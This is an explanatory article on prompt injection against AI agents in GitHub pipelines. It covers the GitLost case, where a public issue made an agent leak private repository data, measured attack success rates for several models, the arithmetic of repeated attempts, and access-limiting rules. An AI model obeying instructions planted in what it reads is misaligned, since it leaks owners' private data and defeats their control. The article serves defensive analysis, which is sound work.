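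The fixed limits are more dependable than the AI-based threat detection, because text that misled the agent might also mislead the detector. A script enforcing the limits rejects any kind of change that isn't on its list, however the text is worded.

*Under the hood* does not discuss shared caches, the likely route into Cline's release job, though GitHub's June restriction should close that route. It describes giving the agent a read-only view of the machine's files, with some folders replaced by empty ones. GitHub chose this arrangement so that agents could use the compilers and other tools already on the machine, but it protects a secret only if the secret's folder is hidden.

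Some of the protection comes from refusing outsiders, as in *GitInject*. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, agents that respond to pull requests ignore those from forks by default, though maintainers can allow specific forks or all of them. GitHub also warns that any steps or outside services maintainers add need their own security review. Maintainers can set a budget for each run, which limits the cost of one malicious pull request but not the number of pull requests.

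### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma published GitLost, an attack that made an agent in Agentic Workflows post private data in public. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the tested agent started when somebody assigned an issue, read the issue and posted a reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Instructions in a public issue made it copy private material into its reply.

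The owner had allowed the agent to read the private repository and post comments, and the stranger's text made it do both. The attack therefore did not need to break out of the container or steal a secret. A filter that removes passwords may let such a comment through, because private documents can look like any other text. Checking who started the job might not help either, since a trusted colleague can assign an issue that a stranger wrote.

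SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* calls the flaw critical and notes that the attacker needed no access to the organisation. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) instead attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow. The configuration was certainly a large part of the problem. The token GitHub normally creates for a job covers only one repository, so the owner must have given this agent wider access. If the agent had been limited to the public repository, it could not have leaked the private one.

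The weakness was also already known. In May 2025, Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* discussed a similar attack on a connector that lets models use GitHub. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had shown that an issue in a public repository could make a model reveal information from the user's private repositories.

According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, the researchers said that no code change could fix the flaw, and GitHub had not yet documented it. They are right that nobody can reliably stop a model from following a stranger's instructions, but ordinary software could stop an agent from posting in public after it has read private material. GitHub had said in March that it would add controls based on whether a repository is public or private and on who wrote the text. Until such a control is on by default, owners have to recognise for themselves when an agent that reads strangers' text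 can also read private material and post in public.

### How well models resist

Even a well-designed pipeline is safer with a model that rarely follows instructions from untrusted sources. Anthropic reported tests of this resistance in its September 2026 system card, which covers the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5.1 and a related model. The security company Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The attacker then made 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Gray Swan also built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks.

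| Model | Standard attacker: successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |

These figures are for models that reason before answering, without extra safeguards. Opus 5 looks fairly safe against the first attacker and almost defenceless against the second, so a low failure rate is weak evidence of safety unless the attacker was good. Anthropic also tested a safeguard that inspects outside material before the model acts on it. With it, the stronger attacker succeeded in only 13% to 18% of attempts on these three models, but still broke at least 35 of the 40 scenarios.

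When a request to Fable 5.1 appears to involve hacking, Anthropic's safety system may pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger test of Fable 5.1, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Reviewing code for vulnerabilities might trigger the switch, so for anyone who uses Fable 5.1 as a security reviewer, Opus 4.8's resistance to attack may matter more than Fable 5.1's.

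OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 also vary by type of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules. Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time when the instructions were in material the model read while working, as they would be for a pipeline agent. The two other versions did slightly better, at 3.32% and 2.94%. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attackers, so these rates don't show whose models are safer.

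A failure rate of a few percent sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a success rate of 3.77% per attempt, an attacker has a 54% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and a 98% chance within 100. At Sonnet 5's rate of 0.3%, the chance is 26% within 100 attempts and 45% within 200.

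Yet the standard attacker broke only 7 of Sonnet 5's 40 scenarios (17.5%) in 200 attempts each, well below the 45% expected if every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success. The rate was lower because some scenarios were much easier to break than others. About 24 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in those seven scenarios, where the success rate was about 1.7%. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 82% of the time. Most projects might therefore be safer than the average suggests, while a few would be in much more danger, and maintainers couldn't easily tell which group their project was in.

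An attacker can also send a single message to each of many projects. At an average success rate of 0.3%, targeting 1,000 similar projects this way would mislead about three agents, and no project would receive a suspicious series of attempts.

Anthropic considers its test harsher than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and risk detection when they try repeatedly. That is a fair point about a company's private systems, but it applies much less to open-source projects. Their workflow files are usually public, so an attacker can practise on a copy, as Khan did with Cline's.

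### How much access an agent needs

Supporters of pipeline agents argue that restricting the agents removes much of their value. An agent that runs continuously can examine every change. If it can run code, it can test suspected flaws, which greatly reduced false reports in Mozilla's work on Firefox. It can also write fixes, and Project Glasswing's backlog suggests that fixes are now harder to get than findings.

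*Repo Assist* (Syme, 2026) describes a more modest use of Agentic Workflows. The agent labels issues, answers questions and proposes fixes for projects whose maintainers have fallen behind. A maintainer reviews its pull requests and has the final say over the code. Syme works for GitHub and has a reason to present the system favourably, but the arrangement shows that an agent can be useful without the power to merge or publish.

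Critics hold that no job should have access to both untrusted text and valuable credentials. Microsoft advises treating an AI job that processes untrusted text from GitHub as high-risk if it also has any of the following: secrets, tools for reading files, or a way to communicate externally. Meta's rule is looser, since it lets an agent combine untrusted text with private data if the agent can't send anything out or change anything. Microsoft began its research after seeing attempted prompt injections in public repositories that used agents from several companies.

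David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre endorsed a simpler rule, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The agent in GitLost broke this rule because it could read the private repository, while the stranger who wrote the issue could not. The date library's labelling agent follows the rule, provided that a separate script applies the label and can do nothing else.

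This rule still allows most of what supporters want. An agent can download and run a stranger's pull request in a sandbox without secrets, since anyone can do that with a public project's code. A scheduled scan of code the project has already accepted can have more access, though that code may still contain misleading comments or a malicious instruction file from an earlier contributor.

The two sides conflict most over tasks that need both kinds of access at once. Some projects can't build their software without a private package store, so a reviewer without credentials can't test changes to that software. Maintainers could supply the packages in advance, but this would take extra work, and a misled agent might reveal what the packages contain.

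Automatic patching is the other hard case because someone has to decide whether to merge the patch, even if an agent writes it without access to secrets and a separate job opens the pull request. Letting the agent decide would save maintainers scarce time, but if it were misled even once, a harmful patch could reach every user. Separating jobs and hiding credentials would not prevent this. Maintainers can reasonably automate labels and other changes that are easy to undo, and keep a person in charge of merges and releases.
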